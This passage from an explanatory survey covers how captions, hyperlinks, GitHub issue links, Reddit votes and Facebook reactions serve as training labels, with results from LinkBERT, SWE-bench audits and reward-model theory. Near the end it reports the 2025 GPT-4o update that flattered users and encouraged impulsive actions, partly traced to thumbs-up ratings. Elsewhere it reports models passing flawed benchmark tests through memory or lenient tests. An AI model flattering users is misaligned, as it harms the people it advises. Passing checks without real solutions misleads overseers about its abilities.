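| IMProv, trained on captioned figures and LAION-400M | 40.5 | 30.5 |

The second and third rows use the same network, so the choice of training images made the difference. Filling in patches usually counts as self-supervised, but the useful signal came from authors who had put inputs beside results. The ability was still limited. A specialised system trained on thousands of labelled masks averaged 63.7 on outlines, and Bar and colleagues' model struggled when an example changed both an object's colour and its size. They write that they "do not have a good answer" to why the method works on so many tasks.

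*IMProv* (Xu, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) added captions, so that a user can also describe the task in words. In a harder test, where the example showed a different kind of object, captions raised the average score on outlines from 23.5 to 26.1, and adding LAION-400M's images and texts raised it to 36.3. Bar and colleagues had likewise found that ImageNet photographs helped when mixed with figures, although the photographs were nearly useless alone. The likely reason is that the model learns to continue a grid from figures and learns what objects look like from ordinary photographs.

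### Pages that mix text and images

Many web pages alternate between text and pictures. A model predicting the next words on such a page can do better by using the earlier images and what the author wrote about them. A prompt that shows three labelled photographs and asks about a fourth has much the same form. Training on these pages therefore gives a model practice at learning from examples in a prompt, which separate image-caption pairs don't provide. Xu and colleagues note that even image generators trained on billions of uncurated pairs had not learned to pick up tasks from examples as language models do. A stricter test would compare a model trained on whole pages with one trained on the same pages cut into single pairs.

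Pan, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries*, extended MagicLens's idea to image generation, using images from mmc4, an open collection of such pages. They grouped images with similar captions, chose the least typical image in each group as the target, and had a vision-language model write instructions for turning the others into it. This gave 2.4 million pairs, although the grouped images didn't have to come from the same page. The trained model could put a particular object into a new scene, as intended, but it also had abilities that surprised Pan and colleagues. For example, given a photograph of Rockefeller Center, it drew the view of New York from the top. They show selected examples of these abilities but don't measure how often the model succeeds.

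The text near an image can also describe it poorly. *Harnessing PDF Data for Improving Japanese Large Multimodal Models* (2025) matched images in PDF files with nearby text. Training directly on these pairs helped only a little, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini write questions and answers about the images instead. When the image and text were imperfectly matched, giving GPT-4o mini only the image led to better results.

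## What do links between pages and records teach?

A hyperlink is a more deliberate connection than two pictures appearing on the same page, because someone chose to link a particular place on one page to another page. But the page's code records only where the link goes and which words readers click. Trainers have to assume a reason for the link, and they have interpreted links in three ways.

| What the trainer takes the link to mean | Who makes such links, and why | Where this fails |
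|---|---|---|
| "These pages are related" | Page authors, to offer background or credit a source | Menus link every page of a site to its home page and contact form; advertisers pay for links to unrelated pages |
| "These words describe that page" | Page authors, to tell readers where the link leads | The words are "click here", or a site owner has chosen flattering words to promote the site in search results |
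| "This item resolves that one" | Programmers, to show that a change to the code deals with a reported problem | One change may deal with several reports, or with only part of one |

Menu links are a problem mainly because they are so common. If every page of an online shop links to its returns policy, a model can learn to predict those links by recognising the shop's name. Researchers often avoid this by using only links in the text of Wikipedia articles, where volunteer editors add links to explain terms.

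### Training on linked pages

BERT, an influential Google language model from 2018, learned partly by judging whether one passage followed another or came from a random document. Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang (2022), in *LinkBERT*, added links to this exercise. Their program pairs each Wikipedia passage with one of three others, in equal shares:

- the next passage of the same article;
- a passage from a random article;
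- a passage from an article that the first passage links to.

The model classifies the pair as one of these three kinds and also fills in words the program has hidden. For example, the article on the Tidal Basin in Washington mentions the National Cherry Blossom Festival, and the linked article on the festival mentions Japanese cherry trees. Given both passages, the model can learn that Japanese cherry trees grow at the Tidal Basin, which the first article doesn't state.

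The earlier derivation for contrastive training carries over to the classification task. Linked and random pairs are equally common, so for passages A and B the best possible classifier satisfies

ln [ P(linked | A, B) / P(random | A, B) ] = ln [ p(A, B as a linked pair) / ( p(A) p(B) ) ]

The right-hand side is pointwise mutual information (PMI), provided that each article is as common in linked pairs as in random ones. Without a correction, popular articles would be more common in linked pairs. Many articles link to "United States", for example, so the model could guess "linked" whenever that article appeared. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore pick linked articles with a probability inversely proportional to their number of incoming links. They did this to make the training data more varied, but it also removes most of the reward for recognising popular pages.

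They then fine-tuned BERT and LinkBERT to answer questions from given documents. Scores measure the overlap with the correct answer, up to 100.

| Questions | Smallest models, BERT → LinkBERT | Middle size | Largest (340 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 49.8 → 54.6 | 76.0 → 78.2 | 78.1 → 80.8 |
| TriviaQA (several documents) | 43.4 → 50.0 | 70.3 → 73.9 | 73.7 → 78.2 |
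| SearchQA (several documents) | 50.2 → 58.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 78.3 → 80.5 |
| NewsQA (one document) | 41.3 → 42.8 | 65.7 → 69.3 | 70.9 → 72.6 |
| SQuAD (one document) | 56.6 → 58.0 | 88.7 → 90.1 | 91.1 → 92.7 |

Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that links help most with questions that need several documents. The smallest models clearly show this pattern, gaining 4.8 to 8.4 points on those questions and about 1.5 on the others. The pattern is less clear for the middle-sized models, which gained more on NewsQA than on HotpotQA. HotpotQA also favours the method, because its makers built many of the questions from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages.

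To test what the links contributed, Yasunaga and colleagues replaced the hyperlinks with pairs of articles that use similar words. The smallest model's HotpotQA score fell to 50.0, almost the same as BERT's, but its TriviaQA score fell only to 48.2. Similar wording was therefore enough for most of the gain on TriviaQA, and hyperlinks added a lot only on HotpotQA, whose questions came from hyperlinks.

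In the other test, they added one or two irrelevant documents to each SQuAD question. BERT's score fell by 2.8 points and LinkBERT's by only 0.5. A LinkBERT trained without the three-way classification lost 2.3 points. Learning to tell linked passages from random ones in that classification seems to have taught the model the similar skill of ignoring irrelevant documents.

### Link text as a stand-in for search queries

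A search engine has to match a short query with a long document, and examples of real queries with known good results are scarce. Ma, Dou and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training for Ad-hoc Retrieval*, used link text instead. "MacBook Pro" might be the text of a link to a page about the laptop, and it is also something a person might type into a search box. They built four pretraining tasks on this resemblance for a model called HARP:

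- Score a query made from the link text and words near it above one made from the target page's own words.
- When the same link text leads to different pages, as "Apple" can lead to the company or the fruit, use the surrounding sentence to choose the right page.
- When a sentence contains several links, score the page behind the most important link highest. (A language model's attention weights decide which link is most important.)
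- Match pages whose links appear in the same sentence.

After further training on real queries from MS MARCO, a Microsoft search dataset, HARP reordered 100 candidate documents for each test query. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.447, compared with 0.418 for BERT. This measure would be 1 if the right document always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

An earlier model in the same test also learned from Wikipedia links. It was pretrained to match an article's opening sentence with a page the article links to, and it scored 0.400, worse than BERT. It had learned which pages are related, but someone who searches for "Apple" probably wants a page about Apple, not one about consumer electronics. The same links can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the trainer takes them to mean.

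Ma and colleagues argue that link text is reliable because the people who run websites write it, though they acknowledge that web links also contain noise and spam. They took HARP's links only from English Wikipedia, whose editors have little reason to write "click here" or to advertise. The experiment doesn't show whether links from ordinary websites would work as well.

Both LinkBERT and HARP ask only whether a link exists. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training for Information Retrieval*, criticised this as a waste of information. Wikipedia's article on Apple links to "consumer electronics" and to "multinational company", but only the first of these links back to Apple. Wu and colleagues treat a link in both directions as a sign of a closer relation, and closer still if the link back comes near the start of the article. They train a model in three stages:

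1. Tell pages that a passage links to from pages linked elsewhere in the same article.
2. Tell two-way links from one-way links.
3. Tell two-way links whose return link comes early from those whose return link comes later.

They report better results than earlier methods on two search datasets and six question-answering datasets. Ranking mutual links above one-way links is plausible for an encyclopedia, since an article on a general subject cannot link back to everything that mentions it. On the wider web, though, two sites may link to each other because their owners agreed to promote each other.

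### Questions built by following links

Developers have since also used links to train *search agents*, which are language models that write search queries, read the results and decide what to look up next until they can answer a question. This training requires hard questions with known answers, which developers now often create by starting from links and working backwards to a question.

For *WebWalker* (2025), an early benchmark, researchers followed links through official websites, a language model wrote questions about the pages, and people corrected the questions. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that starts from a random subject and follows links from document to document. The developers turn what the agent collects into a question and answer, and discard any question an existing model can solve. *Visual-Seeker* (2026) points out that a simple random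 walk produces only straight chains of clues, so its method also backtracks and branches.

*Iris* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two search agents and gives a full account of how the developers built the questions:

1. Choose an answer, find a page about it and collect the pages it links to.
2. Have a language model reduce these pages to a small network of people, places and things and the relations between them.
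3. Have it write a question that leads to the answer through several of these relations.
4. Replace every name in the question with a description, so that the agent cannot simply search for the name.
5. Keep the question only if another model fails to answer it from memory but succeeds when given the network.

A stronger model then answers the questions using live web search, and Iris learns to imitate its successful attempts. Next, Iris trains on its own attempts with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if a judge model decides the final answer matches the one chosen in step 1, and 0 otherwise.

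Much like the training questions, those in the BrowseComp benchmark describe hard-to-find facts through several indirect clues. The smaller Iris model answered 64.7% of them correctly and the larger one 72.6%. These scores rose to 82.2% and 88.6% when the surrounding software cleared the model's history and restarted the question each time the model's memory filled up. The larger model's 88.6% is close to the 88.0% listed for Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model released earlier in 2026. Iris's developers also trained it on other question sets and don't report a version trained without the link-built questions, so it is unclear how much the link-built questions contributed.

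Every answer to these questions is the subject of a page whose links lead to the clues, so they give the agent no practice at finding facts that no page links to. The reward also depends on the builder's answer being right. Step 5 removes many faulty questions, but the checking model works from the builder's own network, so it will miss a second answer that fits if the evidence for it is on a page outside that network.

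The Iris developers found an error of this kind in BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese-language benchmark. A question about the television series *Game of Thrones* asks which family a character joins through her second marriage. The official answer is Lannister, but Iris answered Bolton, which is correct. If this had been a training question, the reward would have penalised the right answer.

### Do agents follow the path the builder planned?

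The reward in reinforcement learning depends on whether the answer is correct, not on how the agent found it. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on several public question sets to see how it reached its answers. One was OpenSeeker, which the Iris developers also used. In successful attempts, the agent made an average of 50.2 searches, but the correct answer first appeared around its second or third turn. In 20% of these attempts, the agent named the answer before any search result had contained it.

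A single turn can include several searches, and an agent may see the right name early without knowing that it is right. Some of the later searches were probably worthwhile checks. Still, the figures show that a long chain of links doesn't guarantee a long search. Deng and colleagues describe four ways round the planned path:

- One page confirms several clues at once.
- One clue is so specific that it identifies the answer alone.
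- The question contains a name or number that the agent can search for directly.
- The model already knows the answer.

To prevent these shortcuts, they choose obscure subjects and take facts from databases and maps as well as web pages. They also make exact details vaguer (1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century") and test each draft question on a strong agent. A model trained on the resulting searches scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, up from 62.9% before this training. The smaller Iris model, trained from the same starting model, scored 82.2%. The two projects used different training methods, but the similar scores suggest that a good question set doesn't have to come mainly from hyperlinks.

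Links can also help agents that never trained on link-built questions. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four agents on HotpotQA. Depending on the agent, 53% to 73% of the pages it needed but never found were one link away from a page in its top three results. The same happened on 2Wiki, another set of questions that need several documents. One question asked where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. Her page came up in the first search and linked to his, but the agent then looked up someone else.

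The HotpotQA figures need some caution because the dataset's questions come partly from linked pages, so the missing page is often one link away by design. Following links is also less useful in practice than the figures suggest. Chen and colleagues' software replaces an agent's repeated queries with searches for linked pages, then chooses which passages to use in the answer, keeping linked ones together. The two parts together raised the share of exact answers on HotpotQA by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while the redirected searches alone raised it by only 0.3.

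### How SWE-bench turns a link into a programming task

On GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, an *issue* reports a bug or asks for a feature, and a *pull request* proposes a change to the code. A programmer who writes "fixes #24" in a pull request is telling colleagues that the change deals with issue 24. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, used these links to build a test of programming ability:

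1. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the Python language.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that named an issue after a word such as "fixes" or "closes", and that changed the project's tests. This left 11,407.
3. They ran the tests on the code before and after each change, and required at least one test to fail before it and pass afterwards. This left 2,294.

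A model gets the issue text and the code from before the change, but not the tests. It succeeds if its own change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

Captions and ordinary hyperlinks have no check like the one in step 3. That check is still incomplete, because the tests and the code change come from the same pull request. Running the tests shows that the change does what its programmer tested for. The model gets to read only the issue, and nothing but the words "fixes #24" connects the issue to the tests or the change.

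Jimenez and colleagues also collected 19,000 linked pairs from 37 other projects and trained a model on them to write the programmer's change when given the issue. This objective rewards the model for matching that programmer's solution, even when a different one would work just as well.

### What the audits found

The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. As scores rose, OpenAI began to examine the tasks that models still failed. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed a random sample, and OpenAI published 500 tasks that passed. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reexamined those 500 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. After a third audit, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

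| Tasks reviewed | Description leaves out something needed | Tests may reject valid solutions | Flawed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks (2024) | 38.3% | 61.1% | 68.3% |
| 138 of the 500 verified tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them reliably (2026) | 18.8% | 35.5% | 59.4% |
| All 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks | not given here | not given here | about 30% |

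The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable. In 2024, three developers reviewed each task and one objection was enough to remove it, so OpenAI says the filter was probably too strict. The second audit covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so its 59.4% is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. For SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. An earlier independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

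Some failures come directly from the link between an issue and a pull request. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the pull request fixed three issues. The task description came from only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the issue they were given and failed the tests for the other two. All three links were correct, but the benchmark treated the pull request as the answer to a single issue.

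In other cases, the programmers made decisions that they didn't record in the issue. A user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, reported that the software ignored one of its settings. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in a later discussion. A task from the code-checking tool Pylint requires a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks like this by looking for the error message that a missing name produces, but they missed this one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports an example from SWE-Bench Pro in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

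A model can pass such tests if it has learned what the programmers did. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. According to the LessWrong post, such tasks measure either the "ability to read maintainers' minds" or memorisation of their work. If developers used the same tests as a training reward, they would reward knowledge of the maintainers' work as well as the ability to fix bugs.

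Tests can also be too lenient, so that an incomplete solution passes. In 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, the engineers who reviewed them chose this as the main fault more often than any other. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, memory or good guesses about what the programmers wanted.

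OpenAI attributes these faults to the records' original purpose. Programmers wrote the issues and pull requests to work with one another, often over long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models, which would replace these web labels with clean ones.

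## What do votes and reactions teach?

Trainers have used votes to choose which text a model trains on and to record which of two answers is better, because votes don't show what is in a picture or a page.

### Votes that choose the training text

GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, is the best-known example of the first use. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how its training text was chosen. The researchers wanted varied text from across the web, but much of what web crawlers collect is unintelligible, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. Instead, they took pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping a link only if its post had at least 3 "karma", which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. A post starts with one point, so two upvotes could be enough. The resulting collection, WebText, had about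 8 million documents. Links served as recommendations here, whereas LinkBERT's training used them as evidence that two pages are related.

GPT-2's loss doesn't include the votes. The model is trained to predict the next word, so its implicit objective is to predict the kind of page that Reddit's members post and approve of. It also gained some abilities that nobody had trained it for. People online often write "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) before a short summary of a long post. When Radford and colleagues added those characters to the end of a news article, GPT-2 wrote a rough summary. The cue raised its average score for overlap with human-written summaries from 15.0 to 21.4, but the summaries were still poor, scoring barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article (21.0).

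GPT-2 could also translate a little from French, which surprised its developers because they had removed pages in other languages. About 10 megabytes of French remained, some of it in English pages where a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it. The model scored 11.5 on a standard translation measure, while the best system trained without translated sentence pairs scored 33.5. Both abilities have since become routine in larger language models.

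These abilities came from the text of the pages. The paper reports no model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text, so it doesn't show how much the votes contributed.

Choosing pages also determines whose writing a model learns from. For GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, OpenAI used a filter that scored web pages by their resemblance to a reference collection, which included WebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter tended to favour papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Reddit's votes can't fully explain this pattern, because the reference collection also contained books and Wikipedia.

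### Votes that rank two answers

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second model that scores each answer. They adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. When the reward model learns from people's judgements, the method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

The usual way to fit a reward model needs only pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The loss for one pair, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, is

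L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

- r₁ is the model's score for the preferred answer, and r₂ is its score for the other one.
- σ turns the difference into a probability that the first answer wins.

This is the earlier cross-entropy applied to a two-way choice, so the best probability is again the true frequency. If answers like the first beat answers like the second 80% of the time, the best difference in scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. When the pairs come from votes, the score estimates how well an answer does in votes.

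The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 such pairs from 18 Reddit communities. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that each pair consists of two comments on the same post, and the preferred comment is the one posted later but with the higher score. An early comment has more time to collect votes, so a later one that overtakes it probably did so for some other reason. But the first comment in a thread can never be the preferred one, so anything typical of quick replies becomes a sign of a bad answer.

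Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, is the other common source. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses both. From Stack Exchange, it takes every pair of answers to the same question that have different vote-based scores.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built the 43,827 training pairs in *LitBench* from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where people write stories in reply to a prompt. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with close vote counts, and used the same timing rule as SHP. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The timing rule may have contributed to the imbalance, since a long story takes longer to write.

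### What else moves a vote?

Researchers have found many things besides quality that help predict a vote, and a reward model can learn from any of them:

- *Time of posting.* Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on pairs that ignored posting times, and its accuracy on their corrected test levelled off at 65%.
- *Length.* With the timing rule but no correction for length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.
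- *Humour.* When they read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, and that many losing stories felt dry.
- *Framing and clarity.* Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, analysed 11 million Reddit posts. Posts that invited a broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and readable writing also did better.
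- *The author's standing.* In the same study, newcomers had about 6% lower odds of a high score.
- *Position on the page.* Stack Exchange has at times fixed the answer accepted by the questioner at the top. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) therefore discards votes that an answer received after its acceptance.
- *The community's norms.* *ComPO* (2024) describes a model that takes the name of the Reddit community as an input. When it wrote for the wrong community, a judge liked its answers less.

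The figures from Goyal and colleagues come from comparing posts after adjusting for author history, timing and community. They estimate cause and effect only if nothing else influences both the wording and the votes. A post's subject could easily influence both.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which r/WritingPrompts stories had done well. It ranked a successful story above an unsuccessful one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then corrected for cues that predict votes without reflecting the quality of the writing, such as the time of day. As they corrected for more of these cues, up to 70, the figure fell towards 73%, which removed about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing.

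What survived was also hard to put into words. Scores based only on stated criteria and simple programs reached about 67% on the same stories. Across the study's seven fields, community votes were harder to capture this way than the choices of editors and prize juries, which makes it harder to replace votes with a written specification.

### Do votes match what people say when asked?

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure called *rater equivalence*, the number of people whose combined judgement would predict another person's judgement as well as a given signal does. For pairs of images posted on Reddit, the difference in net upvotes predicted which image a person would prefer less accurately than a poll of three people did. A score based on hundreds of votes can therefore be less informative than three direct answers, presumably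 because the voters were not comparing the two images.

Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on votes for stories would agree with people who weren't Reddit voters. On pairs of human-written stories, their best model picked the one with more votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model. They then had two OpenAI models write many stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The workers chose the highest-scored story 57% of the time and the lowest-scored story 41%.

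Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that what is learned from the votes carries over to new stories. It is some evidence, since Claude did no better than chance on the same comparison, but the margin is small for a contrast between the best and worst of a large batch. The crowd workers may have had different tastes from Reddit's members, who are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, according to the paper.

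Votes look worse as training data for a general assistant. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on different preference datasets and had another model judge their answers to requests for help. Models trained on SHP, which is built from Reddit votes, did worse than before fine-tuning. Models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of people's comparisons of answers, did much better. The gap remained after the researchers restricted the topics and removed duplicates. They think this is because Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness.

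That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Before learning from pairs, each model learned to imitate the preferred answers, which in SHP are Reddit comments. The test then compared the model's answers with replies written by a chatbot. A model that had learned to sound like a Reddit commenter might lose for that reason alone. A fairer test of the votes would be to keep the same comments, ask people which they found more helpful, and then train one model on the votes and another on people's judgments.

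### What reactions teach an image model

Most image models learn from labels that name objects. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Visual Engagement Signals for Representation Learning*, used people's responses instead. Their model, VisE, learned from public Facebook posts in three steps:

1. Sort comments into 5,000 groups by the words they contain.
2. Sort posts into 128 groups by their mixture of five reactions ("haha", "sorry", "angry", "wow" and "love").
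3. Train an image network to predict both kinds of group from the picture alone.

Jia and colleagues then froze the network and trained simple classifiers on its representations. The table compares VisE with the same network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million object labels. The score for memes is the chance that a classifier ranks a hateful meme above a harmless one. The meme classifiers also received the meme's text.

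| Task | ImageNet labels | VisE, 1.23 million images | VisE, 250 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion a photograph conveys, out of 6 | 44.4% | 45.7% | 53.1% |
| Political leaning of a news image, left or right | 59.5% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Hateful memes | 56.9% | 61.0% | 57.8% |
| Bird species, out of 200 | 62.7% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The bird scores show the implicit objective most clearly. VisE's training rewards separating pictures that people respond to differently, and few people respond differently to two species of sparrow. Adding 249 million posts didn't help, because they gave the model no more reason to tell the sparrows apart. VisE could still learn about birds, though. When Jia and colleagues retrained the whole network on bird photographs, the larger VisE model reached 76.6%, ahead of the ImageNet model's 72.2%.

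VisE had a clear advantage on emotion only when trained on a lot of data. With similar numbers of images, its lead over ImageNet labels was only 1.4 points, which is within the variation between test splits. With a larger network and similar numbers of images, ImageNet labels did better, scoring 62.6% to VisE's 56.3%. VisE moved ahead only with 250 million images, at 69.4%. A network of the same design trained on 940 million images with hashtags, then on ImageNet, scored 56.3%. Hashtags and object labels both mainly describe what a picture shows, so they do less to teach a model how the picture makes people feel. According to Jia and colleagues, the object-trained models tended to label any cat or dog with "joy" or "love", while VisE distinguished between moods.

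Most of this came from the comments. With frozen representations, a VisE model trained only on comments scored 49.2% on emotion, compared with 33.1% for one trained only on reaction buttons. People who comment often write what amused or angered them, which a button press doesn't record.

### What happens when voters disagree?

A reward model gives each answer one score, even if the voters want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as any information that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. It can be the voter's identity, the community, the day of the week, or the question a rater had in mind.

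They prove that under hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. For n options, it is

B(a) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ p(a, b), summed over every other option b

where p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b. In other words, B(a) is how often a wins against a random opponent. (The paper also counts each option as half a win against itself, which doesn't affect the order.)

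This follows from minimizing the loss. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each option's score is zero, which means the option's predicted wins, summed over all opponents, equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give every option any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.

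Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and 20% are not, and that we could measure how useful each of three answers is to them:

| Answer | Use to the 80% | Use to the 20% | Average use | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
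| Essay advice | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9 |
| Grant information | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 |
| Campus photographs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grant information is the most useful answer on average, but the reward model ranks essay advice first. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would not change this ranking, because the poorer students would still cast the same votes. Comparisons record which answer people prefer, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the average usefulness of an answer.

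Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but if a first place scores 1, a second place 0.5 and a last place 0, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.7. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over an option that would win every head-to-head vote as a known failure of the rule. Whether that is bad depends on the case. B is nobody's last choice, so it might be the better answer for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same one.

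The result is less worrying when disagreement is only noise. If each person's opinion of an answer is the average opinion plus random error, and the error is of the same kind for every answer, the Borda order matches the order of average usefulness. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also help, because it stops a small group with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome.

Vote datasets leave out more information than the theorem assumes. If each of the 100 students in the example upvoted whichever of the first two answers they preferred, essay advice would win by 80 to 20. A dataset like SHP would record this as one win for essay advice, so the reward model would get no information about the 20 students who disagreed.

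One partial remedy is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that mixed two kinds of judgement, which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful, without telling the model which was which. A standard reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This works when disagreement is a warning sign, but in the student example it would probably lower the score of the grant information, the answer people disagree about most.

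### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Companies add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to chatbots to collect opinions on their own products, so these votes are not labels from the web's own structure. But they raise the same problem, because a user who presses a button is reacting to a single reply, while the trainer wants to know whether the model behaves well.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI added instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began withdrawing the update.

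OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy only partly to user ratings. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. An earlier company statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so their share of the effect is unknown.

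User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. A small group of users seemed to like the new version in a trial measured partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns.

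## Do wrong labels wash out with enough data?

Captions, hashtags, links and votes sometimes differ from the intended target, yet models trained on them often work well. A common explanation is that errors cancel out with enough data, which is true of some errors, but others become more firmly fixed as the dataset grows. The share of wrong labels doesn't show which kind a dataset has. Researchers have reported shares between 8.0% and 38.5% for real datasets, according to *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020).

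### Three kinds of label noise

The survey sorts label noise by what the errors depend on.

| Kind of error | Depends on | Example | When the right label stays the most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (or *symmetric*) | Nothing | A worker clicks a wrong answer, and every wrong answer is equally likely | With K classes, while fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong |
| Class-dependent (or *asymmetric*) | The true class | People mistake a dog for a cat more often than for a fish | While the right label beats the most common wrong one for that class |
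| Instance-dependent | The individual item | A Honda Civic looks like a Honda Accord from the side but not from the front | The answer can differ between side views and front views |

The car example comes from *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Song and colleagues point out that most methods for handling label noise assume that errors are random or depend on the class, because errors that depend on the individual example are hard to model.

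### When does the right label survive?

Suppose there are K classes and each label has a probability p of changing to one of the others, chosen at random. The right label then appears 1 − p of the time and each wrong one p/(K − 1) of the time. The right label is the most common while

1 − p > p/(K − 1), which simplifies to p < (K − 1)/K

The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

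Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, show that the same limit applies to ambiguous pictures, for which even clean labels would vary. For each class,

noisy share = p/(K − 1) + (1 − p − p/(K − 1)) × clean share

While p is below the limit, the bracket is positive, so the class with the largest clean share also has the largest noisy share. With unlimited data, a model that learns the noisy frequencies therefore chooses the same class as one that learns the clean ones. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, with ten classes each, accuracy fell very slowly until the label error rate neared 90%.

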